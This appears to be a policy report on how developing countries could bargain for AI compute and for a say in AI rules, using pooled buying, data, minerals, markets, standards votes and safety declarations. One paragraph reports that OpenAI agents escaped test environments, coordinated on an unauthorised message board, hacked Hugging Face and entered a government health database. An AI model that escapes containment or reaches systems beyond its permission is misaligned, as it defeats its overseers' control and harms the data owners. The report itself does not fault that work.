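Vaccine makers also had a reason to charge poor countries less. An extra dose costs little to make, and a sale to Malawi does not take a dose from a customer in Germany who would pay more, at least outside a pandemic. Chips have been scarce, so Nvidia would lose a full-price sale for each chip it sold at a discount. When Steibel presented the idea in 2025, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI replied that the problem was not just unequal access, because "everyone needs more". The shortage was real, though she had an interest in saying so because her company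 was raising money to build data centres.

The Gavi model would probably work better for buying the use of AI models. Once a developer has trained a model, serving another customer takes only some computing time. The developer could charge an African health service less than an American bank without losing the bank's business. Developers would also have reason to compete for a joint order from 50 health ministries, especially if the ministries could use open-weight models instead. But a developer could still end the service, so the alliance would need to negotiate notice periods and continuity of service as well as price.

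Finally, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation pledged $750 million to Gavi before its launch. Combining orders can lower prices, but someone still has to pay for the countries that cannot. No company or foundation has offered a comparable sum for compute.

### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in its series held in a developing country, and India, the host, made wider access to compute one of its main themes. Around 90 countries and international organisations, including China and the United States, endorsed the final declaration. It refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which encourages governments to widen access to basic AI resources. Both texts are voluntary, and neither specifies how much compute anyone should provide.

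The specific promises came mainly from the host government and from companies. India said it would add 20,000 chips to its public pool, which serves Indian users. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani announced plans to invest $110 billion and $100 billion over the following years, mostly in data centres and the power to run them. Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion on AI in the global South by 2030. These sums are far larger than the proposed UN fund, but they are investments, and the companies expect customers in return, so the money will go mostly to places with reliable electricity and people who can pay.

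One speaker, the policy researcher Bella Wilkinson, argued that universal agreement on governing AI was out of reach, but that countries with few resources could form smaller groups and perhaps pool compute (Digital Watch, *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, 2026). The summit series has no permanent secretariat to organise such groups. Narayanan and Danish want the UN's Panel and Dialogue to build on the summit's momentum (*Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, 2026).

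The Dialogue has done little about access to compute so far. A month before the New Delhi summit, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that governments agree a framework for access to AI infrastructure, with shared compute and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits. The co-chairs' summary of the July meeting instead records that divides in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop and benefit from AI (the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

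### Do falling prices make bargaining unnecessary?

Developing countries could wait for prices to fall. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold each year. At that rate, a service that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

If prices fall 13-fold a year, a country that cannot afford an AI capability today would be able to afford it later. The wait would be about 11 months for a service that costs ten times what the country can pay, and about 22 months for one that costs a hundred times as much as it can pay. The UN advisory body recommended a fund 27 months ago, and at this rate prices would have fallen about 300-fold since then. Countries have probably gained more by waiting for prices to fall than by negotiating.

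This is a strong argument about price, and it should make the Group cautious about spending years seeking a subsidy for today's models. But Epoch AI measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the price of chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly doubled in the year to November 2026, so companies evidently wanted many more chips even as each task became cheaper.

Benchmark scores also don't show how well a model works for everyone. According to allAfrica, the UN panel's November brief found that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A Wolof speaker may have to wait much longer than the formula suggests, partly because data is lacking.

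How much a delay matters depends on the use. A clinic that gets the best model for reading X-rays a year late loses a year of use, but the model then helps its patients as much as it would have when it was new. A software exporter in Bangalore has to compete with firms that use this year's model, and a central bank has to defend itself against attackers who may be using it too. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best commercial models. Cheaper access to older models does not close that gap for the exporter or the bank.

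The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the lag is longer than a comparison of products suggests. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that capable for several months. Falling prices do not help customers get a model that the company will not sell them. A coalition could ask for early access for its researchers or cyber-defence agencies, but the developer may have held the model back because it is dangerous, and giving it to more recipients would increase the risk of a leak.

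A country still depends on its AI suppliers when the service is nearly free, and this dependence may become more serious as it uses AI for more things. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Most of the Group's members are too small to own such a share. A regional facility with a few thousand chips would not deter a cutoff, but it could keep essential services running on open-weight models if a supplier withdrew.

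A coalition may therefore do better to bargain for reliable supply than for a lower price. It could ask cloud companies and model developers for a year's notice before they end a public service, help in moving to another supplier, and a promise to leave hospitals and schools out of commercial disputes. These terms would cost a company much less than donating chips. They could not override American law, so the buyers would still need a backup system of their own in case the US government ordered a company to stop supplying them.

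## What could these countries withhold: data, minerals, markets?

AI companies have little reason to promise developing countries secure supply or lower prices unless they would lose something by refusing. In September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo) and South Africa mentioned their minerals in UN speeches about AI. Other countries have large markets or data that developers lack.

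Data, minerals and markets each give a coalition leverage only if AI developers need them and cannot easily replace them. The countries that hold them must also be able to act together and withstand the losses from withholding them. In the 1970s every rich country needed oil, but the countries that exported it would not risk their own income for the rest of the Group.

### Data

Developers have already copied most of the public web, partly through Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages. A government that blocked foreign web crawlers today would withhold only what its citizens publish from now on. Copyright owners can still sue over past copying, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American authors' claims over pirated books. But governments own very little of the copied text.

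Developers need new text and recordings in languages that are scarce online, but they can get these cheaply. In 2025 the African Next Voices project released 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages, collected with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $240 an hour. Many languages are also spoken in more than one country. If Tanzania stopped companies from recording Swahili speakers, the companies could record in Kenya or Uganda instead, so Tanzania could not charge much more than recording there would cost.

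Hospital records are harder to replace. The most useful ones link scans and test results to what later happened to the patient, so they take years to compile, and health ministries control many of them. A model trained on patients in Boston may miss diseases that are more common in Kampala. But its developer can still sell it to American hospitals, while patients in Kampala would get worse results.

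Governments may also need what the other side is offering in return for data. In December 2025 Kenya signed an agreement under which the United States would provide up to $1.6 billion for health over five years and Kenya would share health data. A Kenyan court suspended the data provisions a week later. The agreement was about disease programmes, not AI training, but a ministry that depends on aid would find it hard to refuse a similar request from an AI developer's government.

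Users' posts and conversations go directly to the companies, so a government can withhold them only by regulating or blocking the service. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from the country. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and let them object, but Brazil gained no money or technology.

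### Localisation, licences and benefit-sharing

A localisation rule makes companies store or process certain data inside the country. In 2018 India's central bank told payment companies to keep Indian payment data only in India. Because Mastercard failed to comply, the bank barred it from taking on new Indian customers in July 2021, and lifted the ban 11 months later. The rule had force because Mastercard wanted those customers. A small country with the same rule might have lost the service. A localisation rule for AI would also have to cover models. Otherwise a developer could train a model in a local data centre, leave the data there and take away the weights, which contain much of what made the data valuable.

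A licence lets developers use data on stated conditions, usually for a fee. In 2024 Google agreed to pay the American discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year for its users' posts. Researchers at the University of Pretoria have written a licence for African datasets under which users in developing countries get easier terms and others must give something in return. The data's owner has to enforce such a licence in court, and it is difficult to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset.

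Benefit-sharing can tie the payment to what the user of the data earns. The Cali Fund, which governments launched in 2025 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, suggests that large companies using digital genetic sequences contribute 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. For an AI developer with revenue of $50 billion, the second rate would come to $50 million. But contributions are voluntary, and the first was $1,000, from a start-up called TierraViva AI. The flu virus contracts have raised far more because companies must sign them before they get samples.

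The Group of 77's own idea is much vaguer. In Geneva in July 2026, it said it saw merit in "further exploring the concept of 'Data for Development'". It called data a strategic resource, and wanted international support for secure data systems, national rules on data and a larger role for developing countries in the data economy. It did not mention a price or conditions for access. So far, "Data for Development" seems to mean helping countries use data rather than charging others for it.

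Campaign groups want more. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for an end to "AI extractivism" and for data rules that deliver "global equity". It also calls for applying the principle from the climate talks that all countries share responsibility but richer ones must do more. A UN working group on data governance, requested in the Global Digital Compact, is considering how to share the benefits of data and is due to report during the current General Assembly session.

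Synthetic data, which developers generate with a model or simulation instead of collecting from people, weaken all these proposals. Developers can translate English lessons into Hausa, or have a model write programming exercises and test its answers by running the code. Much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from training on problems with checkable answers, which requires no personal records.

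Synthetic data helps least where models are weak. A model that makes mistakes in Wolof will repeat them in the Wolof text it generates, and no simulation can reveal how common a disease is in a district where nobody has tested for it. Withholding data would therefore do little to slow the leading models, but could make them less useful to the countries that withheld it.

### Minerals

On 23 September 2026, DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa, told the General Assembly that AI infrastructure was adding to demand for copper, cobalt, lithium and nickel. She rejected an "old model" in which countries like hers only extract minerals while processing, research and most of the profits go elsewhere (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). She also backed the proposed fund for AI capacity-building (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

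South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said the next day that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI, and linked this to the continent's minerals. ABC Color's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026) presents two parallel demands from him, one for a role in managing minerals and one for a role in writing AI rules. None of these accounts mentions a threat to withhold minerals if the demands go unmet.

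A threat to withhold cobalt would be weak because AI hardware contains only tiny amounts of it. Miners in DR Congo extract cobalt along with copper, and local plants turn it into a crude powder, cobalt hydroxide. Shipments through the South African port of Durban normally take about two months to reach China, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). Chinese refineries make the powder into chemicals and metal, mostly for the batteries in electric vehicles, phones and laptops. Many of the backup batteries in data centres contain no cobalt.

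Some advanced chips have a thin cobalt lining around their copper wires. A layer two nanometres thick across a standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer weighs about 1.3 milligrams. A million wafers, enough for tens of millions of AI chips, would contain 63 kilograms of cobalt if each needed 50 such layers. Even with a lot of manufacturing waste, that is negligible beside the 61,441 tonnes that DR Congo exported in the first nine months of 2026. Chipmakers need so little cobalt that they could easily outbid battery makers for it.

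Other minerals matter more to AI hardware:

| Mineral | Where it comes from | Use in AI hardware | Why the leverage is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile, DR Congo, Peru and many others | Cables, transformers, chip wiring | Many suppliers, and data centres use a small share |
| Tantalum | DR Congo and Rwanda mine more than half | Capacitors on server boards | The two main producers are in conflict |
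| Ruthenium | Mostly South Africa | Hard drives | Flash memory can replace hard drives at a higher cost |
| Gallium | Almost all from China | Power electronics, optical links | Only China can withhold it |

Tantalum would be the obvious choice for a small cartel, but in the same speech Suminwa accused Rwanda, the Group's next chair, of waging war on her country through a rebel movement.

### What export restrictions have achieved

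DR Congo was mining about three-quarters of the world's cobalt when it halted exports in February 2025. Eight months later it replaced the ban with quotas that cap exports at 96,600 tonnes a year (Ncube, 2026, *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper*). The price of cobalt hydroxide more than quadrupled, then fell by almost half from its April 2026 peak, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

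Exports in the first nine months of 2026 were about 42 percent of those in the same period of 2024. At four times the pre-ban price, that quantity would earn 70 percent more than the 2024 quantity would at the pre-ban price. At twice the pre-ban price, it would earn 15 percent less. The restrictions therefore raised export revenue considerably when prices peaked, but that gain has since shrunk or disappeared.

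Some of this was due to weaker demand, larger stocks and recycled metal. The quotas also encouraged exporters to rush shipments out in June, because any quota unused at the end of the month would pass to a state-controlled entity (Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026)). By September Shanghai Metals Market expected the extra shipments to strengthen Chinese buyers' bargaining position.

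DR Congo banned cobalt exports again from 30 November. The ban covers all mines, from industrial to small-scale, according to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026), and the regulator will review it after four months. MiningMX reports that Indonesia, the second-largest producer and another G77 member, could benefit.

DR Congo also wants to do more of the processing. In August it banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, which are partly processed ores, and copper rose to its highest price since January (Diarra 2026, *DR Congo Bans Copper and Cobalt Concentrate Exports, Lifting the Copper Price*). It is too early to say whether the ban will lead to more refineries. Indonesia's 2020 ban on nickel ore exports led Chinese companies to build smelters there, and by official figures the country's nickel exports rose about tenfold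 in roughly five years. Indonesia gained factories and export income, but it gained less control over the technology because Chinese firms own much of the industry.

The best evidence that a country can use minerals to gain access to AI technology comes from China, which refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. When it restricted exports in April 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop work. In July the United States lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a truce that also eased rare-earth exports. China controlled nearly all the refining, and one government could decide to restrict exports. African producers, by contrast, mostly supply raw or partly processed minerals, and buyers could turn to each of them separately.

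African governments are trying to coordinate. Mining Focus Africa's *Africa Takes Control Of Critical Minerals Future at UN General Assembly* describes plans for a September meeting in New York on how to capture more of the minerals' value. The Namibian's *Africa holds 30% of world's critical minerals but earns fraction* reports Lamola's support for a non-binding G20 minerals framework with the same aim.

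DR Congo was also seeking American mining investment on its own that month (Gonzalez, 2026, *Democratic Republic of Congo courts US mining funds*). A partnership it signed in December 2025 already gives American investors the first chance to bid for certain projects, according to ABC News. Using cobalt to press for chips could put that relationship at risk.

### Markets

A company can buy copper from Chile instead of DR Congo, but it cannot replace Indian customers by selling to Brazil, where it already sells. Each government also controls access to its own market.

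Companies want these customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity had offered many Indians a year or more of free access to paid services, presumably because they expected some users to pay later.

For now, users in developing countries probably bring AI companies little money. In the last quarter of 2023, the most recent for which Meta published such figures, Facebook earned $68.44 from each user in the United States and Canada, but $5.52 in Asia-Pacific and $4.50 in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Most of that revenue came from advertising, and AI subscriptions may follow a different pattern. Still, an AI company would probably lose much less revenue by leaving Nigeria than by leaving Canada.

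Companies tend to give in when they would lose less by meeting a demand than by leaving the market. Brazil blocked the social network X in August 2024, and within six weeks X had paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. A company would lose far more by handing over the weights of a frontier model, so the threat of a block would probably fail.

Governments can also set conditions as buyers. A ministry that pays for an AI service can ask for local data storage, tests in local languages or help switching suppliers. Few developing countries have joined the WTO agreement that restricts discrimination in government purchasing, so most could also favour local firms. A developer might not change its contract for Malawi alone, but it would have more reason to if 20 ministries set the same conditions.

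Kenya already taxes foreign digital firms at an effective rate of 3 percent of their sales there. A company with $10 million in Kenyan sales would owe $300,000, enough for seven AI chips at the $40,000 installed price. Other governments seem to have retreated for fear of American retaliation. In April 2025, India abolished its 6 percent levy on foreign companies' online advertising while trying to avoid American tariffs. Canada dropped its digital tax that June after President Trump broke off trade talks.

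### The lapsed ban on digital customs duties

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films, and kept extending the ban. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* says that in November 2025 the United States proposed making the ban permanent. Brazil wanted to extend it by only four years, according to the German broadcaster DW.

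Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, but Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension of the ban, which lapsed for the first time in 28 years, according to BusinessWorld's *US vows to seek WTO alternatives after Cameroon meeting fails* (2026). DW reports that Brazil was protesting over a separate dispute about agriculture, but a campaigner quoted in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* blamed the United States for insisting on a longer "tax holiday for Big Tech". If DW is right, Brazil was withholding its consent to a digital rule Washington wanted as leverage on farming. Developing countries could try using the same leverage to obtain compute.

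But other countries soon weakened that leverage. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that dozens of governments had promised not to impose duties on American digital transmissions. Sixty-six WTO members are also going ahead with their own agreement to prohibit such duties, which will take effect once 45 of them have accepted it, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. Brazil, India and the United States are not part of the agreement.

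The general ban was still suspended in October, when the WTO's General Council met without reaching a decision (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Countries that have not otherwise promised to forgo duties can now charge them, though it is unclear how a customs office would value millions of requests to a chatbot. Many governments already charge sales tax on foreign digital services. The ban never prevented this, and the tax is easier to collect than duties.

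### Sites, power and data-labelling work

Data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, which are hard to get in parts of the United States and Europe. Most G77 members have less to offer than the Gulf states and compete for the same investors.

Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the UN that the global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make decisions about AI, according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*. Yet in October 2025 Malaysia had promised the United States not to impose digital services taxes on American companies, giving up one way of bargaining with them.

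Workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines label images and rate chatbots' answers for AI developers. Companies can move this work quickly. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American firm Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya. Developers also increasingly pay doctors and programmers for specialist judgements, and use AI models to grade other models' answers. Labellers who organised across borders might win better pay, but their governments could hardly use this work to obtain compute.

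### Ranking the sources of leverage

This ranking is a judgement for the Group as a whole, and the order would differ for individual members. Sites may be the strongest asset of the United Arab Emirates, for example.

| Strongest first | Do developers need it? | Can they replace it? | Can the holders act together? | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and public contracts | Yes, especially large ones | No | Difficult, since large members can get separate deals | High for a ban, low for contract conditions |
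| Sites and energy | Yes | Usually, with some delay | Unlikely, because they compete | Lost investment and jobs |
| Health and other public records | For some products | Partly | Possible, because governments control many of them | Less useful tools for their own patients |
| Minerals | Yes, but very little cobalt | Partly, over several years | Difficult unless one country dominates | Lost export income |
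| New language data | For local products | Yes, often cheaply | Difficult, because languages cross borders | Worse models in their own languages |
| Data-labelling work | Less than before | Yes | Unlikely | Lost wages |
| Text already collected | They already have it | No need | Too late | None, as there is nothing left to withhold |

### When one large member makes its own deal

Suppose ten countries threaten to close their markets to an AI company unless it gives their hospitals and universities free use of its best model. The company makes $1 billion a year in profit from the ten, including $700 million from the largest, and free use would cost it $500 million. If it believes the threat, it should agree, because refusing would cost twice as much.

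Now suppose the largest country keeps its market open in return for a new data centre. Refusing the other nine would cost the company only $300 million, less than giving them free use, even if that cost just $350 million. The company would also do better than if it gave in to all ten, as long as the data centre cost it less than $200 million a year. The other nine would have to withdraw their threat or lose the service.

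A member that breaks an agreement to withhold minerals can do even more damage, because it can increase its own output and sell to the buyers the others have turned away. In the bargaining model, the companies' outside option then loses little value, while the countries still withholding minerals bear the cost.

### Would withholding hurt the coalition's own people?

The main objection to these threats is that they would delay AI's benefits for the people who already have the least access to it. If a tool for reading chest X-rays would find 1,000 extra cases of tuberculosis a year in some country, a two-year boycott would leave 2,000 cases undetected, not counting the people those patients infected. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly in September, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Shettima was arguing against too much focus on AI's risks,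 but a government that expects AI to transform its hospitals and farms has the same reason to reject a boycott.

Few of these threats are credible, because governments know their own citizens would be among the first to suffer. Brazilians went without Meta's AI tools for weeks in 2024, and they could at least use a competitor's. Supporters could answer that a short refusal might secure better terms for years, and that a credible threat may never need to be carried out.

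This objection applies much less to conditions on public contracts, since a ministry can buy from any company that accepts them. Countries can also use their data at home. The Indian company Qure.ai trained software on large numbers of medical scans and now sells X-ray tools in dozens of countries. That gives health ministries another supplier without depriving anyone of a diagnosis.

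## Could a coalition shape AI safety standards?

A health ministry that wants safety tests in an AI contract must specify which ones, and it will usually copy them from a standard that somebody else wrote. Trade law encourages this, because WTO members must generally base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, although developing countries have some latitude. Whoever writes AI standards therefore influences laws and contracts in countries that had no part in the drafting.

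### Who writes the standards

| Where | Who decides | The Group's place | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, one vote each | About 10 of 40 full participants | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments | 133 of 194 members | Mostly voluntary, with occasional treaties |
| European standards bodies | European national standards bodies | No vote on the AI standards | Following them can count as complying with the EU's AI Act |
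| Network of government AI testing institutes | The members, by agreement | Kenya and Singapore among ten founders | None |
| Companies' own frameworks | Each company | None | The company can change them |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up their joint AI committee in 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how organisations should assign responsibility for their AI systems, assess the risks and keep records. Auditors can certify a company against it, but it does not limit a model's capabilities.

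National standards bodies send the delegates, many of whom work for companies. The figures in the table are approximate and date from the mid-2020s. At that time, the Group's full participants included China, India, Kenya, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and about 25 more countries were observers. Many of the poorest countries have only a junior ISO membership with no vote.

In principle, developing countries could block a standard there. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the full participants that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Other national bodies with voting rights can also vote on the draft. If the Group's ten full participants voted no, the other 30 voted yes and nobody else voted, the draft would pass, because exactly a quarter of the votes would be against. One more no vote, from a country outside the committee, would defeat it. But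 votes against count only if they come with technical reasons, so a bloc would also need engineers to supply them.

Developing countries have tried to shape an international standard before, in the case of Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML. In September 2007 Brazil, China, India and South Africa, along with several richer countries, helped to defeat it, with 18 of 69 votes against. Its backers revised the text in response to about a thousand comments, and it passed the following March with only ten votes against, eight of them from members of the Group. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed and lost. The opponents forced changes through the first vote but could not keep enough national bodies on their side to win the second.

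The Group has a large majority at the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, but that does not give it the people to write standards, and companies do much of the drafting there. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese firms were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that African, Middle Eastern and Asian governments often adopt ITU standards as policy.

Developing countries have no vote on the European standards for the AI Act, though a Kenyan firm selling a medical AI tool in Europe may have to meet them. These countries could have some indirect influence through ISO and IEC, because the European standards bodies often adopt ISO and IEC standards.

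The testing institutes work most closely on frontier models. Their network began in San Francisco in November 2024 and dropped the word "safety" from its name a year later. Members compare test methods and run joint exercises, but an institute's membership does not oblige any company to hand over its model. The British and American institutes have tested some models before release because the developers agreed.

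Developers decide for themselves which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if they find them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out these decisions. They included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

### The 118 states in none of seven initiatives

In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI reviewed seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. It found that 118 states, mostly in the global South, took part in none of the initiatives, while seven states took part in all of them. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026), who was the body's principal researcher, identifies the seven states as the members of the G7.

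Only G7 members could have been in all seven initiatives, because one was a G7 statement. The number of states in none of them, 118, is more informative, although the count excludes UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted. The Global Digital Compact, which followed within days of the count, covered every UN member. Including it would reduce the 118 to zero, but would not give any of those states a say in how a developer tests a model.

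Developing countries have been slow to join the more demanding texts. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, but Okolo and Raji found no developing country among its 16 signatories in July 2025. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay have accepted the OECD's principles without belonging to the OECD. The voluntary New Delhi declaration attracted far more countries, but it is mostly about access.

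### What happened in Dubai in 2012

Developing countries have used their majority at the ITU before. In December 2012 delegates met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty written in 1988, before the World Wide Web existed. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover parts of the internet, but the United States opposed this. The conference settled on short articles about network security and spam, and a separate, non-binding resolution on the internet.

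African governments also wanted the treaty to recognise every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services. This mattered to countries under American sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan, whose citizens could not use some online services. Iran called for a vote, and the proposal passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then announced it would not sign.

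Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed on the last day. The other 55 included Australia, Canada, Japan and most of Europe, as well as Group members Chile, India, Kenya and the Philippines. The new treaty took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted it, but the 1988 text still governs their dealings with the rest. The right of access therefore did not bind the United States, where many of the companies that had cut people off were based. ITU expert groups later spent years reviewing the two texts without agreeing on what to do about them.

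An ITU treaty guaranteeing access to AI models would probably end the same way. Safety rules are somewhat different because a government can apply them to products sold in its own market, whether or not the maker's country has signed anything. If the 89 signatories had agreed on a common test for AI systems, each could have required American companies to pass it, and the companies would have had to decide whether those markets were worth the cost.

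### What governments said about safety in September 2026

By September 2026 the risks had become less hypothetical. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in July a group of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics. The same day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

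Two days earlier, Finland and Norway had launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

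Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters of the call. The published list has 22 names but covers only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Five of the 20 belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. China and the United States are not on the list.

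The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also wanted every region to have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This is a concession to developing countries, but it offers them help with checking models without promising access to the models.

At the Security Council, the French foreign minister said that AI's capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow down but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few countries set the pace and restrictions hold the others back, existing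 divides will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, so the decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to how governments and companies make AI rules, saying that developing countries should not simply receive standards and norms they had not adequately helped to create (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report). Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, made a similar demand in the General Assembly, asking for rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

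Others disagreed about how much to regulate AI. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Türkiye is not in the Group, but its foreign minister also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. Nigeria's Kashim Shettima refused to put AI's risks first but accepted that people could use it to wage war. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents and not to regulate pre-emptively. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them.

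Whether limits meant to slow AI development also shut out poorer countries depends largely on where regulators set the compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A country with 800 H100 chips, about what the proposed UN fund could buy for each of its poorest recipients, could perform only a quarter of that in 90 days, so a model it trained in that time would fall below the threshold. A shared facility with all 75,000 of the fund's chips could perform 23 times as many operations as the threshold in the same period, so an international cap at that level would prevent poorer countries from pooling their chips for one large model.

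A cap that applied equally to everyone would hold back the leading companies most and give the rest time to catch up. Dar's warning applies better to a cap with exemptions for existing developers, or one that regulators keep lowering as training becomes more efficient. It also applies to restrictions on open-weight models. If governments decided, perhaps with good reason, that the best models were too dangerous to publish, developing countries could lose the alternative that most strengthens their bargaining position.

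In November France launched another text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories call safe AI a common responsibility and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reports that Canada signed it alongside other governments and developers. Bahrain appears to have signed too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

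### The nuclear bargain

Developing countries might offer to cooperate on safety in return for access to AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known bargain of this kind. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate disarmament.

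Inspectors can check whether a country has diverted uranium to a weapon, but they have no comparable test for whether countries are engaging in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty calls for. This imbalance became important in 1974, when India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier governments, including France, which had not joined the treaty either, began meeting separately to agree on export rules. Their guidelines, published in 1978, called for particular restraint in selling the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

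The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa. Many treaty members outside the group objected that suppliers were limiting a right the treaty had promised them. Suppliers answered that the treaty also obliged them not to help anyone build a bomb, and the Indian test strengthened their case. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement to place all its nuclear facilities under inspection, although India had nuclear weapons and still had not joined the treaty. India's large market and American support evidently mattered more than a record of compliance.

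Treaty members did benefit from technical cooperation, including cancer treatment and crop research, on which the IAEA spends roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions. The United Arab Emirates got much more by making a separate deal. In 2009 it promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor extract plutonium at home, and it then bought four reactors from South Korea, which now produce about a quarter of its electricity. The Emirates could pay for the reactors, so the promise only had to remove a political obstacle.

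The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had one chance to renegotiate when they decided how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote, in return for commitments on disarmament and the Middle East. Non-nuclear states could have insisted on a shorter extension and tied the next one to better access to technology. An AI safety agreement could include a renewal date so that its members can renegotiate the terms.

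### Where the nuclear comparison holds

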